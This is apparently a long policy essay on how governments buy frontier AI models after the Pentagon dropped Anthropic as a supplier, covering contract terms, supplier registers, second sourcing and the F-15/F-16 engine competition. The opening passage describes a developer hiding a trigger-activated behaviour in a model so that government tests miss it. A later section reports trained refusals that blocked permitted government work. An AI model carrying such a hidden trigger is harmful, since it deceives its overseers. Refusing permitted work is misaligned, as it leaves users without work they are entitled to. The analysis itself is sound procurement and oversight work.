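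The arithmetic holds only if the test prompts resemble the real ones. A developer could hide a behaviour by training the model to show it only when a particular place name or date appears. The developer would not need a connection to the server to trigger it, because the government's own reports would eventually contain the name. If the testers never use that name, they could run a million tests without finding the behaviour. No one can yet rule out such a trigger by inspecting a model's weights.

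Anthropic gave the California court evidence that the government's existing tests would be enough to catch a planted fault. The government offered no evidence that they would miss one, and the court was entitled to hold that against it. As a general claim about frontier models, however, Anthropic's position is too optimistic, because a careful saboteur would design the fault to get past the tests.

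The Pentagon doesn't contest that it decides when to install each new model, which gives it a good deal of protection. It can keep the old model running, give the new one to a few users first and compare the two models' work. It can also withhold some of its test prompts from the developer, so that nobody can train a model to pass them, and put its most important questions to models from two developers, which are unlikely to share a planted fault. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argues that the Pentagon did not reasonably consider operational controls before it excluded the company. The California court found no discussion of any less intrusive measure in the government's record.

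None of these precautions covers a model the government has not yet received. A test of today's Claude is weak evidence about next year's, so a buyer that mainly wants future models will always have some of this risk.

### When a refusal is a fault

At the July hearing, the government's lawyer cited the 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as an example of what the Pentagon feared. The agency had tried to use Claude for a permitted purpose, and a guardrail had stopped it. The lawyer said a similar guardrail could endanger soldiers and civilians in a war. Judge Lin replied that the agency had been using the commercial model.

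The agency therefore had a version with restrictions that Anthropic had designed for the general public. A public health agency has to ask about dangerous germs, and Anthropic trains Claude not to help people make biological weapons. An over-cautious safeguard is a likely explanation for the problem, although the court's order doesn't describe the prompts. During the contract talks, which ran from December to March, Anthropic emailed the Pentagon to say that the problem was "almost resolved". The California court found no evidence that the agency considered the restrictions malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic had dealt with them.

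In September the D.C. Circuit, applying a different statute, judged refusals more harshly. The majority wrote that restrictions trained into Claude had stopped it from doing work for government users "on more than one occasion", and treated this as support for excluding Anthropic. The third judge dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

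Each court had a point. A refusal stops work whether it is a mistake or a policy, so the agency needs a substitute either way. But the cause matters a great deal when the agency decides what to do about the supplier, because the supplier can usually correct a mistake.

The majority also observed that a government could secure a contractual right to any lawful use and still find that the model refuses some lawful requests. Anthropic trains Claude to follow broad principles, such as weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy, and no one can list in advance every request that a model trained this way will decline.

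When a model starts refusing work, the agency should give the same prompts to the supplier's government version and to a rival's model. If only the commercial version refuses, the agency has probably bought the wrong product. If every model refuses, the prompts may resemble something that all developers try to block. A refusal that first appears in a new version deserves more suspicion, especially if the supplier did not announce the change and is slow to fix it. Testers also have to look for answers that are worse than they should be, because users may not notice the problem and so won't report it.

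### A register of uses

On 2 March, three days after the President's order, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". A department that already had a register of its dependencies could have responded immediately.

The register should list each use of a model separately, since one contract may cover both trivial and vital work. It should also include models inside contractors' products. Defence contractors supply the US government with products that contain Claude or that they made with its help. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on what the ban meant for such products.

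In the invented register below, importance runs from 1 to 5. Months to replace is the time needed to approve, test and install a model that is not yet ready. An alternative counts only if officials have approved it for the information involved and staff have tried it on the task. The score is importance times months to replace, divided by the number of alternatives plus one. The last column gives the score if the main model's cloud host fails and takes down every alternative that runs on it.

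| Use | Importance | Months to replace | Alternatives ready | Score | Score if the host fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping to select targets | 5 | 12 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Translating intercepted messages | 5 | 6 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Summarising secret reports | 4 | 9 | 2 | 12 | 36 |
| Finding flaws in software | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Drafting routine letters | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Target selection ranks first in both columns, so it should get a second source before any other task. Summarising secret reports looks safer than translation while the host is working, but both alternatives for summarising run on that host and would fail with it. An auditor could add similar columns for the loss of an integrator or an order against a particular developer.

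The formula is crude, and officials should overrule it where they have good reason to. The estimates of how many months replacement would take are probably its least reliable inputs. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. At the July hearing the government's lawyer gave the completion date as 30 September. An injunction had suspended the designation in the meantime, so the delay may have had legal as well as technical causes. An office can check its own estimate by doing a day's real work on the alternative.

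## Writing contracts that leave the government free to act and to leave

Once a government knows which uses would suffer most if a supplier disappeared, it can write contract terms to protect them. It should do so before anyone builds software around the model, while it can still walk away and the supplier knows it.

US agencies most often buy AI as if it were ordinary commercial software, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). This typically gives them only the rights in the vendor's standard licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). If an agency buys a frontier model without asking for anything different, the vendor's terms usually include the developer's usage policy.

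### American purchasing rules

In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to favour buying AI made in the United States and to avoid getting locked in to one vendor, for example by requiring data and models they can move elsewhere. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, so it gives no protection against lock-in on classified military networks.

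The Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a memorandum Hegseth issued on 9 January, required the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. It also required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Programme managers had to demand interfaces and documentation good enough for another company to connect its product without the main contractor's help. Open interfaces make it easier to leave a supplier, but Hegseth gave no instructions about notice, help with leaving or running a model after its contract ends.

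The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts that many agencies share, has written much more detailed terms. GSA published a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and a second in June. It issued the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reported that officials could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October and stays in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule. It does not cover agreements that the Pentagon negotiates for itself.

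### What "any lawful use" covers

An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a model without asking the supplier's permission. A commander can plan an operation without checking a usage policy, and the supplier cannot later object that the contract forbade it. In return, the supplier may ask for more money, protection from liability for uses it advised against, or a right to monitor the model.

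The clause does little about trained refusals, as the D.C. Circuit observed. In its March draft, GSA barred models from refusing work because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but said vendors did not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. So a vendor would have had to switch off a filter that enforced its own policy, but could have left a trained refusal in place. To deal with trained refusals, an agency needs a separate promise from the vendor, such as a maximum refusal rate on an agreed set of prompts and a deadline for fixing faults.

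A permission can also fail to bind the model's owner, because the company that signs with the government is often an integrator or reseller. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) points out that the June draft extended to developers who might not be party to the main contract. According to Will, the final clause applies only to subcontractors that handle government data. It may therefore not cover a developer that hands over a copy of its model and never sees the data, although the main contractor remains responsible.

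Developers can lose control in the same way. According to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*, the Pentagon once used OpenAI's models through a contract with Microsoft, and OpenAI's own policies did not apply to that use.

In March, GSA wanted a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". By June it had settled for one limited to the work described in the contract, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). An office that buys a tool to summarise documents gives up little by accepting the narrower licence, because it can place another order if its needs change. The Pentagon has a better reason to want the broad licence, because an army in the middle of a campaign has less time for new paperwork.

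### The terms other developers accepted

OpenAI published part of its classified agreement on 28 February and added to it on 2 March. The agreement lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes", subject to some limits. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, or take over other high-stakes decisions that require human approval under the same rules.

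These limits largely repeat rules that already bind the Pentagon, and the Pentagon writes some of those rules itself. Hegseth's January memorandum created a board that can waive requirements not found in statute. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen it. The published text is less clear, because it gives a date for only one policy, the January 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, which it cites for testing requirements. The rest of the contract may settle this, but The Intercept (2026) reported in March that neither side would release it.

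The surveillance limit became stronger within days. The February text banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The March addition bans intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. OpenAI also says the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. But the March wording covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. Amodei had warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and a ban on deliberate surveillance would not prevent that.

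Much less is public about the terms Google and xAI accepted. Toh and Mullins think the Pentagon's deals since its break with Anthropic, including Google's, appear to give it more control over how it uses the models. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* mentions a plan to put xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks but doesn't describe the terms. If officials followed Hegseth's January order, both companies' newer contracts allow any lawful use. They may also contain promises like the ones OpenAI obtained, but outsiders can't check.

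### Who should set the limits

The government argues that decisions about how the armed forces fight belong to the president and Congress, who are elected and answer for them, and not to an unelected software company. Michael, whom Toh and Mullins quote, said that no single private company should control the military's rules and policies. The government also argues that soldiers need to know before an operation that their tools will be available throughout.

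The best evidence for the worry about certainty comes from a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that this was an offer to relax the policy. Even so, an officer can't sensibly plan an attack around a phone call to a vendor. The parties could have avoided the problem by letting a named official grant exceptions and inform Anthropic afterwards, though Anthropic might have thought such a ban was worth very little.

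Congress has decided little about military AI, which weakens the argument from democratic authority. It has required some reports and set up some offices, but it has made no substantive rules on which applications the military may pursue, according to an article in Lawfare. Where no statute applies, "lawful" in practice means whatever the department's own lawyers approve, often in secret. The demand for any lawful use also came from a cabinet secretary's memorandum rather than a vote.

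Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions and defended the remaining two on different grounds. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake would be so grave. In January Amodei wrote that the proposed limits were based on knowledge of how these models fail, and that Anthropic was not questioning the department's expertise in running operations.

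A developer knows a good deal about how its model fails, and Hegseth himself called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" when they met in February. But the Pentagon can also test a model, and it knows more about weapons and battlefields. Unreliability is also temporary, so it justifies a ban only until a model passes an agreed test. Anthropic needs another reason for a ban that lasts longer, and it gave one when it told the court that giving up the limits would go against its founding purpose and values. A company may refuse to sell on those grounds, but they give it no claim to technical authority.

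A disclaimer would not have addressed the concern about reliability either. Anthropic could have written that Claude was unfit for autonomous weapons and left the Pentagon to take the risk. That would have protected the company from blame, but not the people outside the contract whom a faulty weapon might kill.

Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can lawfully buy location records, and a model could combine millions of them into a history of one person's movements. If Anthropic is right, "any lawful use" permits too much, but the fault would lie in the law, and one company's refusal does not correct it. The Lawfare article points out that the government will get unconstrained AI from someone else, and that only legislation survives a change of supplier or president.

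Daniel Castro of the think tank ITIF reached a similar conclusion before the break, arguing in ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* (2026) that neither executive pressure nor private contract terms should settle such questions. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman calls regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate" in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026).

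The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* recommends using procurement to turn legal and policy aims into technical requirements while engineers are still designing a system. A legal review of a finished weapon comes too late to do that. This is a good argument for putting tests, logs and human controls into a contract, but a weaker one for setting surveillance policy that way, because a contract binds one supplier, is often secret and eventually expires.

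Governments can also make policy by contract, and their terms may affect people not involved in the purchase. The Pentagon's requirements can become de facto rules beyond the military, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026). GSA's drafts required vendors to follow "unbiased AI principles", which the final clause mostly replaces with reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, still sees some room for an official to coerce a vendor.

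Congress is the right body to decide on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Until it does, a developer can decline to sell for a particular use, and the government can buy elsewhere. The California court found it undisputed that the Pentagon could choose its vendor.

### What a restriction on paper can do

Anthropic could not enforce its bans through software or see how the Pentagon used Claude, but the bans could still affect behaviour. A department's lawyers may advise against a forbidden use. An integrator that has accepted the policy may refuse to build a tool that breaks it, and an employee who learns of a breach may report it. The Pentagon's determination to remove the bans suggests it expected its own people to obey them, although it also objected on principle.

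OpenAI relies less on the written terms than Anthropic did. It keeps "full discretion" over the safety software it runs alongside the model, and can update the classifiers, programs that look for forbidden uses. OpenAI is therefore more likely to notice a breach than Anthropic was. It may also be better able to interrupt work, the danger Michael described when Anthropic was the supplier. On the published evidence, the Pentagon accepted weaker written bans and more technical control by OpenAI.

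| Breach | How the injured side finds out | What it can do | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government uses the model for a banned purpose | Through monitoring, if the supplier has any; otherwise from staff, contractors or the press | End the agreement, refuse to renew it or claim damages | A copy on government servers still works |
| The supplier's filter blocks a permitted use | Users see refusals | Suspend use, demand a fix or terminate | The work needs another model |
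| The supplier trains a model on government data | Through logs and audits, if the contract provides them | Terminate and claim damages | Nobody can easily remove the data from the trained model |
| The supplier withdraws a model without the agreed notice | The service stops or the supplier announces it | Claim the cost of a replacement | Compensation arrives long after the disruption |

OpenAI names termination as the remedy for a breach by the government. Terminating would hurt the developer, which would lose its revenue and any influence it had over later uses. It may also be slow, because standard federal commercial contracts require a supplier to keep working while a dispute is pending. A developer that stops at once could therefore itself be in breach. Whether OpenAI's agreement contains such a term is not public. Damages would be hard to calculate too, because the developer's main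 loss would be to its reputation.

The government has the stronger remedies under GSA's clause. It may suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with a performance problem. It may also terminate for cause. In the June draft, suppliers had won the right to written notice and a chance to correct the problem before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

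### Data, prompts and fine-tuned models

Terms on data ownership stop a supplier from learning a government's secrets or using them to improve products for other customers. They also let the government take its records to a rival supplier. Under GSA's March draft, the government owned everything that went into the model or came out of it, and the supplier could not train on any of it. Suppliers will want to keep what they owned before the contract, and some will ask to use the government's data in return for a discount.

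Owning its documents is not enough to protect the government's secrets, because patterns of use can also reveal them. A sudden rise in questions about one port might give away an operation even if nobody outside can read the questions. The final version of GSA's clause therefore also protects "government usage context". Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) defines this as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support an inference about its nonpublic activities.

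Suppose a customs agency pays to fine-tune a closed model, or train it further, on its inspection reports. Under the March draft, the agency would own the customised version and the developer would keep the base model. The customised version can't run without the base model, so the agency could use it only with the developer's consent. The agency's training examples would be more useful if it changed suppliers, because it could use them to fine-tune a rival's model. If an agency wants to be able to take the fine-tuned model with it, it should start from an open-weight model or buy a lasting licence to the base model.

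The March draft also required vendors to export data in open formats, with enough information about its structure to rebuild it in another system. Vendors can reasonably charge for this work. Unless the government gave other instructions, the vendor had to delete the data and the customised models when the contract ended, so an agency that did not ask for a copy in time could lose both.

Prompts are easy to copy but may not work as well with another model. Staff may have spent months finding instructions that make Claude write reports in the right format, and Gemini may respond to them differently. Test sets transfer better, because a question with a known good answer can be used to judge any model. Under the March draft, the government owned its tests and did not have to show them to the vendor. An integrator may hold the prompts and the records of past answers, so the agency needs the same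 rights against the integrator.

### Notice before a model changes or disappears

A notice period gives an agency time to test a replacement before it loses its current model. In the March draft, GSA asked vendors to make a reasonable effort to provide the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends the final clause to private buyers because it combines notice with access to the new model and buyer-run tests. An agency given only notice would not know whether the new model works before losing the old one.

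Keeping an old model available costs vendors money, because it takes up chips that could serve a newer one. They will ask for a fee, a short support period or a soft promise such as "reasonable effort".

Thirty days' notice may be enough to run a test set but is much too short for a lengthy accreditation. ChatGPT took almost two months longer than OpenAI had expected to reach GenAI.mil. An agency should base its notice period on its own estimate of replacement time, so a use that would take nine months to replace needs about nine months' notice. Hegseth's aim of fielding new models within 30 days of release would shorten replacement time but would give testers less time to find faults.

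The final clause also gives vendors seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers worse. This requirement helps most when the developer runs the service. A government with its own copy of the model mainly needs notice of when the developer will stop supporting it.

### Help with leaving

A departing government may need the old supplier's engineers to explain how the system works, move the data and remove the software safely. Another supplier might be less willing to help than Amodei was, especially after a quarrel. A contract can set the number of hours of help, the rates and the deadline. The supplier will want payment even if the government never uses the hours, because it has to keep people available who could be doing other work.

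GSA's final clause does less than this. If the government terminates for cause, the contractor must pay decommissioning costs, but only up to 25% of the value of the affected order. Suppose an agency cancels an $8 million order for cause and spends $5 million removing the system. The contractor owes at most $2 million, and the agency pays the other $3 million. The contractor doesn't owe these costs if the agency leaves because a rival has a better model, which may be the most common reason to leave, so the agency has to budget for an ordinary departure itself.

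### Running the model after the contract ends

A government with the right to keep running a model after its contract ends doesn't have to accept poor renewal terms just because a replacement isn't ready. GSA's March draft gave the government an "irrevocable" licence that the vendor could not cancel early, but the licence lasted only as long as the contract. With a contractual option to keep using Claude, the Pentagon could have phased it out over six months without an order.

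The two sides can estimate what the option is worth. In the earlier example, a service is worth $100 million to the state, costs the developer $20 million to provide and sells for $60 million. If the state could keep running the old model during a stalemate, and that were worth $20 million to it, the price of a new deal would fall to $50 million. A developer that foresees this will want the original contract to include up to $10 million for the option. It will probably also ask for an end date, strict security for the weights and no duty to fix faults.

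The option can fail if the model needs something the developer still controls, such as a licence key or safety software that the developer runs. The cloud host also has to agree to keep serving the old model. Better models appear within months, so the option loses value quickly, and a year is probably long enough for most uses.

An open-weight model comes closest to giving an agency a permanent right of use, though the model's licence and the purchasing rules can still restrict that use. GSA's final clause relaxes some foreign-control requirements for "fully open" models, whose developers publish their data and code as well as the weights. It does not relax them for models with only their weights published, so an agency that plans to fall back on one should check who made it before signing.

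## Keeping a second supplier ready

The right to keep running an old model gives a government time, but the government still needs another model to move to. It can start looking when it loses the first one, or it can keep a second source, meaning another supplier ready to do the same work.

### What makes a second source real

The register of uses counted an alternative only if officials had accredited it for the information involved and staff had tried it on the task. To be ready, a second supplier also needs a connection to the same data and software, and it should already be doing some of the live work. An unused contract does not count, because nobody knows how long the remaining steps would take.

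Suppose an office uses one model to translate 10,000 intercepted messages a day. If it sends 1,000 of them to a second model, its translators learn what mistakes that model makes, and its engineers notice when an update breaks the connection. They couldn't learn either from a year-old comparison of the models. The office also has to know whether the second supplier's host has enough approved chips for the other 9,000 messages. The surest way to find out is to send all the traffic to the second model for an afternoon.

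If the second model is worse, this lowers the quality of some everyday translations. The office could give it only unimportant messages, but would then learn little about how it handles important ones. It is probably better to send some important messages to both models and use the better translation. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sees another benefit. She told DefenseScoop in *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) that people who can compare several models' answers begin to appreciate that the systems don't all work the same way.

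The arms maker Lockheed Martin said in March that it expected "minimal impacts" from giving up Claude because it did not depend on any single vendor of language models "for any portion of our work" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Lockheed had good reason to sound unworried, and outsiders can't check the claim. But "any portion" is the right standard, because a company with five suppliers can still have a task that only one of them can do.

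### The Pentagon's path from four suppliers to one and back

The Pentagon did not meet that standard in 2025. On 14 July it made four awards, worth up to $200 million each, for AI that carries out tasks in several steps, but it did not specify the missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which could not take over secret work because it handles data only up to Level 5. Claude, accessed through Palantir, was the only one of the four companies' models in use on the classified networks.

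OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic on 27 February 2026. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced its eight agreements for Levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still settling details. The Pentagon gave no starting dates or sums and did not answer DefenseScoop's request for more information, so outsiders could not tell which companies already had full authorisation. OpenAI and SpaceX already had models in military use, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). Most of the others were still candidates to become second sources.

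Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that the department said using several vendors would help it avoid lock-in. Emil Michael told CNBC the same day that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that he wanted both open-source and proprietary models. In September he added that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because that supplier might have fallen behind its rivals. The same argument applied in July 2025, when the department could have started connecting the other three suppliers.

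By September the Pentagon was in a much better position. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that all the work on Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting platform, had moved off Claude months earlier. If ChatGPT and Grok now each do a useful share of that work, the Pentagon has a real second supplier for Maven, but Michael did not say how much each model does.

The unclassified side moved more slowly. ChatGPT and Grok did not join Gemini on GenAI.mil until more than 13 months after the awards. The platform had almost 1.7 million users by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

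The break also created openings for smaller companies. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported that Smack Technologies, which has 19 employees, and EdgeRunner AI were suddenly hearing from generals and investors. Second Front, which helps technology firms meet the requirements of secure Pentagon networks, described a "massive increase in demand". Moving from calls and demonstrations to live work takes much more effort, and a company of 19 people is very unlikely to train a frontier model, but it could still be a good second source for a narrow task. The buyer should ask whose model the product runs on, since a product built on ChatGPT offers little protection against losing OpenAI as a supplier.

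### What the US Air Force got from a second engine maker

Armed forces have been second sourcing weapons for much longer. In the 1970s Pratt & Whitney was the only maker of engines for the US Air Force's new F-15 and F-16 fighters. Its F100 engine was light and powerful, but it wore out quickly and sometimes stalled so badly that the pilot had to shut it down and restart it in flight. That was especially dangerous in the F-16, which has only one engine. Pratt argued that it had met the specifications, and it and the Air Force could not agree on who should pay for a fix.

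The Air Force already knew that a sole supplier could be expensive. When the Navy dropped out of the engine programme, the Air Force had to renegotiate with Pratt alone, and the cost rose by $522 million (*The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was*, Defense Acquisition Research Journal, 2025). Some of the increase probably came from the smaller order rather than Pratt's bargaining position.

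After losing the competitions to supply engines for the newest fighters, General Electric (GE) built a trial engine with its own money in 1975. The Air Force paid for limited development from 1979 and full development from 1982 (Camm, 1993, *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*). *The Air Force and the Great Engine War* (Drewes, 1987) reports that even then, many insiders thought the contest was a hoax to make Pratt & Whitney more cooperative. In February 1984, the Air Force ordered 120 engines from GE and 40 from Pratt & Whitney.

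The Air Force gave Pratt a share of the order even though Pratt had asked a much higher price per engine for anything less than the whole order. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, calculated that the split cost more than giving the whole order to either company. The Air Force expected to recover the extra cost through lower prices in later rounds and better service, and it also wanted a larger production base and protection from disruption. GAO accepted this as reasonable in its *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984). The two companies then competed for a share of each year's order, and by fiscal year 1988 Pratt had won back more than half.

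Camm explains that a sole supplier can use any surprise to reopen an agreement on better terms for itself. With two suppliers, the Air Force could respond by giving the other company more of the next order. Many participants thought the warranties were the key to the competition's success, because they forced each company to reveal how well it expected its engine to perform. An AI buyer could similarly ask two developers to guarantee a maximum refusal rate, or two years of support for a model, and compare their prices for the guarantee.

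How much the competition saved is still in dispute. Sullivan (2007), in *Defense Acquisitions*, gave Congress Air Force figures for the first four years that showed savings of nearly 30% on buying the engines, about 16% on running them and about 21% overall, compared with the programme's original estimate. Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition*, studied this competition and a later one for Navy engines. They found savings of 11 to 18% on purchases, compared with what a sole supplier would have charged as it gained experience. Nobody can observe what Pratt would have charged without a competitor, but the lower range is probably the safer guide, because it leaves out price cuts that experience would have brought anyway.

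The Air Force mainly wanted reliable engines and got them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an “Engine War”* (2009). Drewes reports that the Air Force expected to cut the cost per flight hour, maintenance hours and engine removals by 30 to 50%, and that it had been unable to make GE's engine stall. Competition may not have been the reason for the reliability. Woolsey and colleagues found that the new engines were no more reliable than others of the period that had faced no competition, and they point to tougher development tests that engineers introduced in the 1970s. They are more confident that competition made the companies responsive, since both agreed to terms such as firm prices and warranties.

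### The cost of keeping two

The argument returned in the 2000s over the F-35 fighter. Pratt made the main engine, and GE and Rolls-Royce were developing an alternative that would fit the same aircraft. Three official studies calculated the percentage savings needed from competition to recover the cost of the second engine. GAO put the figure at 10.3 to 12.3%, and the Pentagon's cost analysts put it at 25%. Woolsey and colleagues put it at 40% if the companies competed only on purchases, or 18% if they also competed on support.

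Much of the disagreement was about upkeep. Sullivan estimated the extra cost of a second engine at $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion, and assumed it would add nothing to the cost of sustaining the aircraft. Woolsey and colleagues estimated $8.8 billion, in dollars of a slightly different base year, including $4.6 billion for operating and supporting two designs, which covered repairs, engineering and software among other things. In 2011, Congress agreed to end the second engine program, and some officials complained that short-term budget pressure had driven the decision, according to *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was*.

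A second AI model needs upkeep too. Each new version has to go through testing and approval, and staff have to maintain two sets of prompts. If a government budgets only for bringing in the second supplier, after a year its backup will be an old model that nobody has tested recently.

Paying for development is a smaller problem for AI than it was for engines. The Air Force had to help pay for GE's engine, and Drewes thinks it could afford to only because the government revived the B-1 bomber, whose engine shared many parts, tools and manuals with GE's. OpenAI and Google train their models mainly for other customers, so the Pentagon only has to pay to bring the models onto its networks and keep them ready.

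*Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) examines when a second source lowers the price of a weapon. In the paper's model, a developer makes the first batch under contract, and its costs fall with practice. A second company then bids against it for the rest. Only the developer knows its true costs, so it has an incentive to exaggerate them. Under the contracts that cost the government least, a developer that reports high costs loses production of the new weapon, and the government buys an even more expensive alternative. This stops a developer with low costs from claiming that they are high. An AI buyer can apply the same pressure by being willing to use a worse or more expensive model when its preferred supplier charges too much, but the supplier will believe this only if the other model is ready to use.

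Doing all of an office's work also helps the incumbent developer keep its lead, because it learns where its model fails there and its rivals don't get that practice. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* models two rounds of buying in which producers learn by doing and pay to enter, and finds that splitting the orders sometimes lowers the expected total cost. This is a reason to give the weaker model some work now, even at a small loss.

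*The effects of competition on defense contractor pricing behavior* (1988), a study of five parts of the Sidewinder missile, supports the same conclusion. It found that the original suppliers cut their prices more after a second source appeared. But two companies that expect to share every order may prefer not to compete hard. *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* describes a theory in which splitting orders strongly encourages collusion unless the bidders are unsure of each other's costs. Frontier developers are probably unsure of each other's costs because their models and computing costs change quickly.

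### Working out what a second source is worth

Apart from any effect on price, a second supplier insures against losing the first. Suppose a government has a 5% chance each year of losing its AI supplier, and six months without the service would cost it $400 million. If that cost builds up evenly, a second supplier that cuts the gap to one month saves about $333 million each time a loss occurs. At a 5% chance per year, the expected saving is about $16.7 million a year.

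That assumes the second supplier is always available when the first is lost. If 40% of such losses would hit both suppliers, the second helps in only 60% of cases, and its value drops to $10 million a year. The table also includes a supplier that has only a contract and would need five months to get ready, and one that already does enough live work to take over at once.

| State of the second source | Months without service | Saved each time it works | Yearly value if no losses are shared | Yearly value if 40% are shared |
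|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract only | 5 | $67 million | $3.3 million | $2 million |
| Accredited, connected and tested | 1 | $333 million | $16.7 million | $10 million |
| Also doing live work | 0 | $400 million | $20 million | $12 million |

Suppose that keeping the second source in the middle row ready costs $12 million a year. It is worth having only if less than 28% of losses are shared. The government should therefore be willing to pay up to $6.7 million a year more for a backup that shares none of the main supplier's weaknesses than for one that shares 40% of the losses.

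The assumption that costs build up evenly would probably fail in a war, when the first weeks without a model could be the worst. If half of the $400 million fell in the first month, the source in the middle row would save only $200 million each time and be worth $10 million a year, or $6 million with shared losses. A source that could take over at once would still be worth $20 million a year, or $12 million with shared losses, so live work is far more valuable to a government that expects to need its backup during a crisis.

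The 5% is the hardest figure to estimate. The Pentagon broke with its only classified supplier about two years after American defence agencies started using Claude, but that is one case, in which the customer made the decision, and too little to support a yearly rate. An official can instead calculate how high the risk must be for the backup to pay for itself. In the middle row, if the backup costs $12 million a year and 40% of losses are shared, that threshold is a 6% chance of a loss each year. Most officials will find it easier to say whether the risk is above or below 6% than to name a figure.

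### Failures that reach both suppliers

The shared 40% can come from any layer that two suppliers have in common. Jet engines show how serious a common fault can be. Woolsey and colleagues report that the US military grounded Harrier jets ten times over engine problems in the years after 2000, and that the worst episode affected two-thirds of the fleet for as long as a year. A second, independent engine design would have kept more aircraft flying. Different aircraft can also have related engines. Sullivan warned that Pratt had derived its F-35 engine from the one in the F-22, so almost the entire fighter fleet could come to depend on similar engine cores from one company.

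Suppliers with independent designs can still have shortages at the same time. In 2026 the Air Force asked industry whether any company besides its existing suppliers could build its fighter engines, as Aero Corner reports in *The Air Force Wants Someone Other Than Pratt & Whitney and GE*. The Air Force was worried about production delays and shortages of critical materials across the existing engine makers, according to MiGFlug's *A New Engine War for the F-15EX and F-16*.

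For AI, the cloud host is usually the first shared dependency to check. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all run clouds and were among the eight companies in May, so the Pentagon could put its main model and its backup on different clouds. It has not said where each model runs.

A chip shortage wouldn't immediately stop models that are already running, but a backup supplier may not have enough chips to take over the full load. Developers' commercial computing capacity can also overlap. In May 2026, Fortune's Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Anthropic was renting a data centre from Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX makes the rival model Grok. A buyer that kept one company as a backup for the other would have to ask whether they share any classified servers, which the rental alone doesn't establish.

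The Pentagon's more immediate problem is its integrator, Palantir, whose software gives Maven's users access to both ChatGPT and Grok. Either model can replace the other if OpenAI or SpaceX fails, but neither helps if Palantir fails or demands new terms. A simple protection would be a second, plainer program that lets analysts search the same data and question the models without Maven. It would be slower to use, and analysts would have to practise with it.

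A policy can also remove several suppliers at once. Developers block some of the same requests, so a defence laboratory's backup model may refuse the same requests as its main one. A new law or government order could cut a customer off from several developers on the same day. An open-weight model running on the government's own machines would avoid some of these risks.

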